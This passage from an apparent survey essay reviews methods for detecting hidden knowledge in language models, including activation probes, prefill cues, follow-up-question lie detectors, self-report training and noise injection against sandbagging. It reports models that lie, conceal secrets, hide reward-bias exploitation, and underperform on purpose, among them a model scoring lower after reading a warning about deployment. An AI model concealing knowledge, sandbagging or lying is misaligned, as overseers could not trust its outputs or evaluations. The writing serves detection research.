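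A hypothetical network has two activations per token. In one known question, the right option has the activations (3, 4) and the wrong ones average (2, 1), a difference of (1, 3). In another, the difference is (1, 1). The average of the two differences, w, is (1, 2), so an option's score is its first activation plus twice its second. A researcher tells the network to answer wrongly and asks which animal's milk is the main ingredient in traditional feta, and it answers "camel".

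| Option | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | (2, 1) | 4 |
| Sheep | (1, 4) | 9 |
| Camel | (4, 1) | 6 |
| Reindeer | (3, 0) | 3 |

"Sheep" has the highest score, so PIR takes it to be the answer the model recognises. To flag possible concealment, Dingeto calculates a divergence score:

D = highest score − score of the option the model chose

Here D is 9 − 6 = 3. If the model had answered "sheep", D would be 0. A model that had never learned anything about feta might give the four options scores of 5, 6, 5 and 5, so D could not exceed 1. When the answer is wrong, a large D therefore suggests concealment and a small D suggests ignorance. For this test, Dingeto calculates w from an earlier version of the same model, before it was trained to hide or forget answers. An inspector without that earlier version can't use the test in this form.

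Dingeto calls PIR "reference-free" because it needs neither a separate honest model nor a collection of labelled true and false statements. But someone still has to know the right answers to some questions and which of them the model answers correctly. Ten such questions were enough for PIR to pick out the hidden answer 82% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, the main model in the study. The known questions can also come from a different subject. A direction calculated from questions about hazardous science found 81.5% of the answers in MMLU, a broad academic test. Dingeto also tried a version that finds w without labels, from the main way a question's options differ. It was almost as accurate, though labels still helped to choose between several candidate directions.

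### Checking that the probe isn't reading the reply

Dingeto told eight models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi) to answer against what they knew. PIR picked out the right option 70–87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. A fairer comparison is the unknown-item baseline, PIR's accuracy on questions that the model can't answer even when it tries, which was 28–40%. This baseline can exceed 25% if, for example, right options tend to have more detailed wording than wrong ones. PIR beat it by at least 40 percentage points on every model.

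If a model always lies about two-option questions, a probe can score well by detecting which answer the model is about to give and choosing the other. Dingeto built a two-option probe that scored 0.985 when the training and test examples came from the same situation, but it fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on lies. That failure is a good reason to distrust near-perfect results from two-option tests. PIR passed the honest-to-lies test, since a direction calculated from honest answers still found the right option when the model gave a wrong one.

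The next experiment used steering to test whether the model uses the direction. Dingeto took questions the model could answer and added a multiple of w to the residual stream at the tokens of a wrong option. Gemma 2 9B then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that makes the model output the option's letter had no effect at those tokens, so w was not working just by making the model output that letter. In Phi-4, steering succeeded 12.2% of the time.

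So whatever w measures has some influence on the answer. But more than four times out of five, the addition didn't change the answer. Dingeto also removed the direction to show that the model needs it, but the result was inconclusive.

PIR's accuracy depends on the choice of layer, as with the probes that Mallen and colleagues trained. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was highest at layer 24 of 43 and fell back towards the baseline in the last layers.

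Inspectors also need to know whether the divergence score works better than just looking at the output. Dingeto measured how well each approach separated hidden answers from unknown ones in three versions of Gemma 2 9B. One answers correctly only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The other two, from other researchers, are a password-locked model, which shows its ability only when given a password, and a circuit-broken model, whose training disrupts its processing when unwanted content comes up.

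| Model | AUROC from activations | AUROC from output | AUROC from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | not given |
| Password-locked | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Activations added something, but not much. The password-locked and circuit-broken models give their wrong answers with low confidence, which is detectable from the output probabilities alone. Dingeto also sorted a model's lies by how confidently it gave them. As confidence rose, the output-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the divergence score's AUROC stayed near 0.95. If this holds beyond the one model tested, PIR would be most useful for confident lies, which are also the hardest to catch by other means.

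The evidence for PIR is weaker when there is no ready-made list of options. For open trivia questions, Dingeto used the model's own sampled answers as the options. In a model trained to hide answers, PIR found the hidden answer 74% of the time, but a method that used only the text of the options found it 68% of the time.

### Concealment and erasure

A model that gives a wrong answer may still be able to give the right one. The knowledge is concealed if some prompt or trigger brings out the right answer without retraining, and erased if none does any longer, even if retraining might restore it. The difference matters most for unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. A developer who has used it wants to know whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped mentioning it.

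Dingeto claims that PIR can tell these cases apart. Its accuracy stayed high for models whose answers a prompt could still bring out, and fell to about the unknown-item baseline after unlearning:

| Model | PIR accuracy | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained with a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B, password-locked | 93% | about 30% |
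| Gemma 2 9B, circuit-broken | 90% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after unlearning | 36% | 35% |

The last two models both had 85% accuracy before unlearning. The definition of concealment doesn't mention PIR, so the pattern doesn't simply follow from how Dingeto sorted the models.

The boundary is less clear than the table suggests. In another model, Zephyr 7B, unlearning lowered accuracy from 91% to only 46% or 51%, depending on the method. When Dingeto made Gemma 2 9B unlearn cybersecurity alone, accuracy on that subject fell to 34%, below its baseline, but accuracy also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry. This is the best evidence that the effect is specific to the unlearned subject, and it comes from a single training run. Several of the models that hide answers also come from one run each, so nobody knows how much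 the figures would vary if the training were repeated.

### What a low reading leaves open

If an inspector applies PIR to a model after unlearning and finds that it recognises nothing, that is not enough to certify that the knowledge has gone, because a low reading has other possible explanations.

The model may never have had the knowledge. Dingeto accepts that PIR can't distinguish this from erasure, although a high reading from an earlier version of the model would show that it once had the knowledge.

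The knowledge may still be in the weights even though the activations no longer show it. The unlearning method in the last two rows of the table, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, distorts the model's activations on the forbidden subject, and PIR reads those same activations. A low reading therefore confirms that the distortion worked, but not that the facts are gone. Dingeto cites several studies in which light retraining restored much of what a model had supposedly forgotten. A model that relearns a subject so easily probably hadn't lost all of it. Dingeto doesn't dispute this and claims only that the knowledge is out of reach when someone uses the model as it is.

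Low accuracy may mean that the measurement itself failed. When Dingeto first applied PIR to a Gemma 3 model that had been told to hide its answers, the accuracy was 38.9%, almost the same as for Gemma 2 after unlearning, even though the Gemma 3 model knew the answers. A few very large activations had dominated the score, and accuracy rose to 73.5% once Dingeto put every activation on a common scale. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the knowledge had been erased. A positive control guards against this mistake by checking that the method still works where it should. Dingeto's positive control in the unlearning experiment scored 75%, so this kind of failure does not explain the low accuracy there.

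A model trained against this kind of reading can also defeat it.

There is also a problem with the test models. *Did you lie?* found that models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, so a detector that finds no hidden belief in such a model may be right. The paper therefore introduces 13 newly trained models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these than on models that had only been prompted to lie. Dingeto got high readings from trained models, but nobody seems to have tried PIR on these 13, which would be a harder and fairer test.

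### Getting the model to write the answer

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by finding a cue that makes the model output the hidden content. If the cue didn't supply the content and the model was unlikely to guess it, the model must have had it or been able to work it out.

Cywiński and colleagues compared several techniques for doing this. Besides the models that hide a secret word or the user's gender, they trained one to follow instructions written in a simple code without revealing their meaning. A small language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret from the information each technique produced.

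The most effective technique was to begin the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. A variation began the user's next message instead and had the model complete it. With these techniques, the auditor uncovered the user's gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time. Methods that read the activations, including the logit lens, helped less.

The secret word was an exception. Hardly anything worked when the researchers asked for it directly, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Results improved when they wrote the start of the network's reply and also asked for the word in another language.

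These results fit the argument for second cues well. The models could refuse without retrieving the secret, so their activations often revealed little about it, but completing the sentence "My secret is:" required them to retrieve it. The opening words don't indicate the user's gender, and guessing would be right only half the time.

Secrets may be unusually easy to extract from models trained to keep them for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies models that withhold information for commercial and political reasons. Chinese developers train their models not to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects and compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts with the help of a Western model. Alibaba's Qwen3 models usually evaded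 these questions or answered falsely, but they occasionally answered correctly, which suggests that they contained the facts even when they did not report them.

Two simple cues worked best. In one, the researchers dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a plain piece of text in which an unbiased AI was about to speak. In the other, they put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. Both cues also made much larger models more truthful, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. The second cue helped even when the earlier exchanges were ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness, so it may work mainly by disrupting a habit the model learned for short conversations, and only partly by encouraging honesty.

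Beginning the user's message, which had worked well on the secret-keeping models, made the Qwen3 models less truthful than asking them normally. If the researchers had tried only that cue, they might have concluded that the models didn't know the facts. This is also a problem for the definition of erasure, which requires that no prompt brings the answer out, because researchers can only show that the prompts they tried did not. None of the cues that Casademunt and colleagues tested got rid of every falsehood.

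The researchers also asked the censored models whether their own replies were accurate, presenting each reply as if another model had written it. The models judged the replies almost as well as an uncensored model did. A linear probe on the activations did about as well as this questioning on the smaller Qwen3 model and worse on the larger one.

### Asking a liar something else

A cue can be unrelated to the hidden content. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model unrelated questions just after it might have lied. Some were about lying in general, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" Others were simple factual questions, and some made no sense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"

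The researchers asked each of 48 yes-or-no questions in a separate fork. They returned to the moment just after the suspected lie and continued from there with only that question, so that no answer could affect another. A logistic regression then used the answers to estimate the probability that the model had lied. The researchers trained it on answers from GPT-3.5, which they had told to lie about facts.

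The detector worked almost perfectly on new topics and often on other models, though it did worse than chance on one of five versions of LLaMA-7B. In role-playing scenarios where lying was merely useful, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, its AUROC was 0.76. When the model went along with a user's mistaken suggestion, the AUROC was 0.42 using the model's answers and 0.74 using the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The nonsense questions worked well in most settings when scored with these probabilities. This is hard to explain and probably makes the method harder to evade.

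However, Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector seems to measure whether a model is currently inclined to lie, and may not detect lies as such. Its estimates closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It raised false alarms when a model had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, and missed lies when the model had since been told to be truthful. An inclination to lie is a kind of latent content, but it is very different from the answer to a question, so the detector does not reveal what the model is hiding. The models were also early ones, and GPT-3.5 often lied in reply to the factual follow-up questions too, which a more capable liar might not do.

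### Training a model to report on itself

If a suitable cue doesn't exist, researchers can try to create one through training. *Split Personality Training* does this with a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, that researchers can switch on and off. The model replies as usual with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on and add a special token and an instruction to review the reply. The model then writes a critical report.

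They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that, like the chocolate-loving Haiku, had learned to exploit invented scoring biases. It had also learned never to admit this. When asked to review its replies without the adapter, it never admitted to exploiting a bias. With the adapter, it detected 96.6% of the replies that exploited a bias and correctly cleared 95.3% of those that didn't, for an overall accuracy of 96%. The original Llama, which had never learned about the biases, was 72.2% accurate on the same replies.

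The adapter clearly brought out information that an outsider lacked, but this may not have been information about how the model had written a particular reply. The model's weights stored the list of biases, so the model could have read its own reply like any other text and noticed an item from the list. When the researchers switched on the adapter in an empty conversation, the model often admitted to having such biases and listed the tricks it had learned.

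In the standard version, the adapter is also on while the model rereads the conversation, so the activations differ from those that produced the reply. A variant that leaves the earlier activations unchanged would be a better test of access to them, and its accuracy was lower, at 85–87%.

The researchers tried to estimate how much their method depends on a model's knowledge of its own reasoning. They trained one copy of a Gemma model to review its own replies and another to review replies by Qwen, whose reasoning Gemma could not have known. They then swapped the instructions attached to the replies, so that a reply written under neutral instructions appeared to have been written under biased ones, and vice versa. The swap lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for Gemma's own replies and by 4.5 for Qwen's. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own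 reasoning, and the other 4.5 points to surface cues. They call this split approximate, and it depends on the assumption that the two copies did not differ in any other relevant way.

Training doesn't always produce a cue that works on new kinds of deception. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open models in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. On the kinds of lie included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training on a wider variety of lies didn't help.

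The detectors' limited transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do one thing also worked on models that pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Meanwhile, a much larger Qwen model with no special training scored 0.98–0.99 when simply asked.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that in some cases the model has no access to what it is supposed to report. In one setting, the model saw examples with stars beside the correct answers and learned to choose whatever had a star. It then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the justification receives no information about the star's influence, the model is making up a reason rather than hiding the real one. The labels were also a problem, since about a quarter of them changed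 when GPT-5 reviewed them.

Split Personality Training transferred better. On Qwen3-14B, it was 90.6% accurate on topics left out of training, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. The Gemma version, however, did very badly on invented statistics unless it had trained on them. The method's designers tried to keep only training examples in which the model seemed aware of what it was doing wrong, which may explain part of the difference.

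It may also be easier to make a model honest than to make it a good judge of lies. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got their best results from general training against deception and from prompts that encourage honesty. Casademunt and colleagues found that after similar training, the smaller Qwen3 model revealed 73% of the facts over ten attempts, up from 26%. The training covered none of the censored subjects, so the model must already have had those facts.

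### Noise as a kind of ping

Adding random noise to a network is the nearest counterpart to pinging the brain. Like the bull's-eye in the human experiments, the noise contains no information about the hidden content, so any right answer must come from the network or from luck.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used noise to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. They added a small random number to each of the model's weights and repeated this at a hundred strengths, with five different sets of random numbers. They then calculated an improvement ratio:

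φ = best score with any noise / score without noise

If a model is already performing as well as it can, noise should make it worse, so φ should stay close to 1. It will usually be slightly above 1 because the best of hundreds of attempts is partly luck. If a model is holding back, noise may disrupt the cause before it damages the ability itself, and φ should then be clearly higher.

The results matched this prediction. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were trying to do well, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that were told or trained to underperform. A simple classifier given only the ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

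Some of the largest ratios may be less impressive than they look. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, and the models were prompted to choose wrong answers. A model that always follows this instruction scores 0%. If noise makes it answer at random, it will score about 25% on questions with four options, without showing any knowledge.

The school mathematics problems are better evidence, because a randomly guessed number is almost never the right answer. On these, noise raised the score of a password-locked model about fivefold. Tice and colleagues also had Mistral Large come across a note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Nobody had told it to underperform, but it got only 66.6% of 30 problems right. With noise, two versions got all 30 right, and neither mentioned the warning in its written reasoning.

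Other attempts have worked less well. Cywiński and colleagues added noise to the activations of their secret-keeping models, rather than to the weights, and it hardly helped. The small improvement came mostly from text that had become less coherent and contained accidental clues, such as an emoji that suggested the user's gender.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared ten models and another had to work out which were underperforming on purpose. Noise and probes both looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the game, when they knew which models were holding back. They warn that this is not strong evidence that either method would have helped during the game. Someone inspecting a real model has to decide how much noise to add, and how large an improvement counts as suspicious, without knowing whether the model is holding back.

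## Does the probe find the content or compute it?

A probe that gives the right answer may have computed it from information that the network held but never combined. Or the network may have held the answer but not used it. Sceptics raise both possibilities when someone claims that a probe has revealed what a network knows.

### Adding two digits

Suppose a network reads bookings such as "row 3, seat 5" and prints them on theatre tickets. The task doesn't require adding the two numbers, and the network never adds them. At some layer, one activation holds the row and another holds the seat, so this booking gives (3, 5). A researcher then trains a flexible probe, itself a small neural network, to output the row plus the seat. The probe outputs 8 for this booking and is also correct on new ones, but it computes the sum itself from the two activations.

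Defenders of probes would recommend a linear probe, on the grounds that it is too simple to work anything out. But a linear probe can add. With a weight of 1 on each activation, its score is:

s = 1 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 8

It can't tell whether the sum is odd, though. The digits 0 and 1 are enough to show why:

| Activations | Sum | Odd? | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | no | b |
| (0, 1) | 1 | yes | w₂ + b |
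| (1, 0) | 1 | yes | w₁ + b |
| (1, 1) | 2 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b |

An odd sum needs a positive score and an even sum a negative one. The two scores for odd sums add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two scores for even sums. Two positive numbers can't have the same total as two negative ones, so no choice of weights works. Logistic regression trained on all 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9 would give every pair a 50% chance of an odd sum. A flexible probe can solve the problem. For the digits 0 and 1, with r for the row and t for the seat, it only has to calculate:

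odd = r + t − 2 × max(0, r + t − 1)

If a linear probe succeeds at this task on some layer, the network must have already combined the digits. The probe would fail if no activation depended on both digits, however many activations the network used for each.

How much a linear probe proves depends on the content. It is easier to show that a network holds a fact than that it holds a sum, because the probe may be able to add the numbers itself. "Hartford" cannot be calculated from "capital" and "Connecticut", so a simple probe that prefers Hartford to other plausible cities, and does as well for states missing from its training data, must draw on something the network learned.

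*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a probe that may have computed its answer instead of finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", a flexible probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the correct label is singular. A linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the flexible probe detected signs of a plural and of a name separately, then combined them itself.

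### The text already contains the information

Many researchers have concluded that probes should be simple. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite. In their view a probe should estimate mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

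The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. If odd and even sums are equally likely, H(T) is 1 bit. The two digits together determine whether the sum is odd or even, so H(T | R) is 0 and the activations carry the full bit. A flexible probe finds all of this information, but a linear one finds none. The best probe for measuring how much information is there is the most accurate one, however complex it is.

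But the same definition makes the measurement nearly pointless. According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation can increase the information that its input carries about a property. A network calculates its activations from the text, so they can't carry more information than the text does. If no two texts give the same activations, the activations can't carry less either, so the activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, whatever the network has learned.

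Mutual information assumes an ideal reader who already knows every capital. For that reader, the phrase "the capital of Connecticut" determines the answer, even though it doesn't mention Hartford. The network's weights are the same for every input, so they add no mutual information. But they can turn the phrase into activations from which a reader who knows no geography can extract "Hartford".

Pimentel and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how easy information is to extract, though they don't offer a measure of it. Their experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and from vectors that depend only on the word itself. In English, the uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits without either input, 0.39 bits given the word vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's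 activations. In six of the languages, BERT was no better than the word vectors, and in most of those it was slightly worse. An ideal reader could never do worse with BERT, so the probes must have failed to extract information that was there.

### Comparing a probe with its score on random labels

Hewitt and Liang had already proposed a more practical check, the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They then calculate:

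selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Flexible, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Flexible, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger flexible probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the hidden units to ten barely lowered accuracy and made the probe much more selective.

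Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe relies on it less.

Pimentel and colleagues object that knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. There is a more serious problem in the theatre ticket example, where a linear probe can give the row plus the seat perfectly but can't learn a random number for each pair of digits. Its selectivity is therefore high, even though the network never added anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which is too strong because random labels can show that a probe is memorising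 but not that it is doing a simple calculation.

A control is more useful when it preserves the shortcut a sceptic suspects the probe of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will correct its answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning do this more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. For the control probes, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and label but removed any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

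### Counting the bits

In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed description-length probing, which measures how hard a property is to learn as well as how accurately a probe predicts it. Imagine a sender who has both the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible:

1. Send a few labels without using the activations. If there are two equally likely labels, each costs one bit.
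2. Have both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to shorten the next batch. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
4. Retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat.

Suppose 1,000 labels are split into batches of 10, 90 and 900. With network A's activations, the probe gives the right labels a probability of 0.9 in the second batch and 0.98 in the third. With network B's activations, it is still at chance in the second batch but also reaches 0.98 in the third.

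A: 10 + 90 × 0.152 + 900 × 0.029 ≈ 50 bits

B: 10 + 90 × 1 + 900 × 0.029 ≈ 126 bits

Two probes can end up equally accurate even though the property is easier to learn from one network than from the other. Labels that are easier to learn have a shorter description. Labels that a probe has to memorise need a long one, because the probe can't predict the label of a word it hasn't seen. But a probe can quickly learn to add two digits, so a short description doesn't show that the network computed the sum.

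### Content that the network never uses

Even if a network computes an answer, its later layers may not use it. Neuroscientists have a similar worry about the brain. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the idea that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the brain represents it. They count a state as a representation only if it carries information that the rest of the system uses.

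One of their examples is a study in which a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 65% from V5, an area specialised for motion. Most cells in V5 respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half of those in V1 do. A later study found a bias in V1's responses, absent from V5, that seems to explain the difference in accuracy. Ritchie and colleagues call even linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they use any difference that separates the classes, whether or not the brain uses it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation, similar to the theatre tickets example, in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. This works because each form can be derived from the other.

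With a network, unlike a living brain, researchers can delete the information and see what stops working. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe and removed its direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Here u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until linear probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they ran BERT on the remaining activations to predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

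| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Words right before | Words right after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In these tests, BERT could see the words it had to predict. Probes could read both part of speech and phrase ends, but only part of speech mattered to BERT's predictions. Across all six properties tested, a probe's accuracy didn't predict how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions, though six is a small number. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So BERT may make a little use of phrase ends.

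### Removing a direction without removing the information

Many researchers remove only one direction, which is quicker. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how this can mislead. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). Performance collapses if the later layers read the first copy, but is unchanged if they read the second. In both cases a new probe immediately finds y in the second copy, so neither result shows whether the network needs y.

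Jiang tested small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. After a single direction was removed, a new probe matched the original probe's accuracy in every case checked. On that task and one about rearranging objects, removing a single direction reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing directions repeatedly, up to a limit of 100, reduced it by 78–98% in nine out of ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The models had therefore depended on information that seemed irrelevant when only one direction was removed.

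Other networks make little use of information that a probe can read. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read how deeply brackets were nested, but removing this information hardly affected the models. Blocking attention to the bracket at the top of the stack, the one that has to close next, ruined their performance. Jiang's bracket models did depend on depth, probably because Jiang had trained them to report it.

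Repeated removal is also limited because it deletes only what linear probes can find. In one of Jiang's training runs, linear probes could no longer detect whether the number of ones was odd, yet the model still solved the task. It may have kept the answer in a form that linear probes miss.

### Why a good direction for reading can be bad for steering

Removal tests whether a direction is necessary for some behaviour, while steering tests whether adding it is sufficient to change that behaviour. Steering is weaker evidence that the network already held the information, because adding a direction can change behaviour even if the information wasn't there before. Dingeto's steering of the recognition direction is evidence of this weaker kind.

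The best direction for reading may also be a poor choice for steering. Imagine that one activation holds truth plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise. A probe can read truth perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But truth changes only the first activation, so a change from false to true moves the activations along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also disturbs the second activation, which the network may use for something unrelated. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general formula for such a probe:

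w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

The difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, is the change in the average activation from one class to the other. Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and multiplying the difference by Σ⁻¹ reduces the probe's weight on directions where this within-class variation is large.

The problem also affects real truth probes. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined one on Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and ranked the features by how much the probe relied on them and by how much the model did. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that the probe and the model shared flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones.

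*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem by restricting the probe to directions that strongly affect later layers. The restriction made the probes much better for steering and largely preserved their ability to detect the concept.

Steering may fail even if the network uses the content. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that one direction controlled whether the models began a refusal, but a direction for correctness gave no comparable control. A model can always refuse, but a general push towards correctness can't supply the particular fact that a right answer requires.

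### Activating an idle pathway

Researchers can also swap activations between inputs. They process one text, copy an activation, and insert it while the network processes another text. To swap only the part along a direction v of length 1, they calculate:

h′ = h + (p_other − p) v

Here p is the strength of v in the original activation and p_other is its strength in the other activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap can produce an effect that the network itself never produces, although swapping seems safer than steering because the inserted amount comes from a real input.

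Their simplest example takes a number x, computes three activations (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The third activation does all the work. The first also holds x, but it has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Now swap along the direction halfway between the first and second activations, from an input of 5 into an input of 3:

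(3, 0, 3) becomes (4, 1, 3)

output = 0 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5

The output changes to 5 even though this direction does not normally carry the number through the network. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from an activation that has no effect on the output and uses it to switch on one that is normally idle.

The researchers found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for a direction that, when swapped, would make the model favour the wrong name. Swapping the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the layer's entire activation increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream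 passed the same check, as its reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction over 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

This check doesn't settle every dispute. Makelov and colleagues accept that in their three-activation example, a different choice of axes would change which direction counts as idle. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues, who hold that such effects can still be meaningful. It also notes that even the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the 123.6% from swapping the whole residual stream, so a direction that has more effect than the whole activation isn't necessarily an illusion.

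### What an auditor needs

An auditor may not care whether the network uses what a probe finds. Ritchie and colleagues mention brain–machine interfaces, which decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Their designers want the limb to move correctly and draw no conclusions about how the brain uses its own signals. Similarly, an auditor can act on a probe that reliably detects false answers. Unused content may also matter later, because a network that represents a user's nationality without acting on it in one conversation might do so in another, or after more training.

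This defence works better when the network computed the content than when the probe did. If the probe adds the row to the seat, the auditor could have done the same from the booking, and has learned nothing about the network. Li and colleagues' comparison with a reader that sees only the text therefore matters as much for probes as for verbalizers. A probe that relies on features the model ignores may also be fragile, because later training could change those features without affecting the model's performance.

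### What would settle a case

Suppose the theatre's network must also print "gate B" whenever the row plus the seat is 10 or more. It might store the sum, or it might store only the row and seat numbers and combine them at the last step. To find out, a researcher could run the network on a booking for row 3, seat 5, and replace its activations along the direction the probe uses to read the sum with those from a booking for row 4, seat 8.

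If the network holds only the digits, the probe's direction gives them equal weight, and the swap changes (3, 5) to (5, 7). The ticket then shows gate B, but with the wrong row and seat. If the network keeps the sum in a separate activation and the probe reads it there, the swap changes (3, 5, 8) to (3, 5, 12), and the ticket shows gate B with the correct row and seat. This second result would be strong evidence that the network had added the digits, because the swap changed everything that depends on the sum and nothing else.

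The researcher could then delete the separate activation. If the network got the gates wrong but still got the rows and seats right, it must have needed the stored sum. Jiang's check wouldn't help, because a new probe could always add the digits again.

Swapping or removing the content is a useful test only if some output depends on it. Otherwise, the best evidence is a linear probe that detects something it couldn't have calculated from separate pieces of information, such as whether a sum is odd, and that clearly outperforms an equally simple classifier trained on the text. That would show that the network had combined those pieces, even if it never used the result.

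## Was anything held before the cue?

As in the marzipan example, a network may work out its answer only after a second question prompts it to. This is hard to test with facts, because a model can draw them from its weights whenever someone asks. It is easier to test with content that doesn't exist until the model makes it up, such as the secret object in a guessing game.
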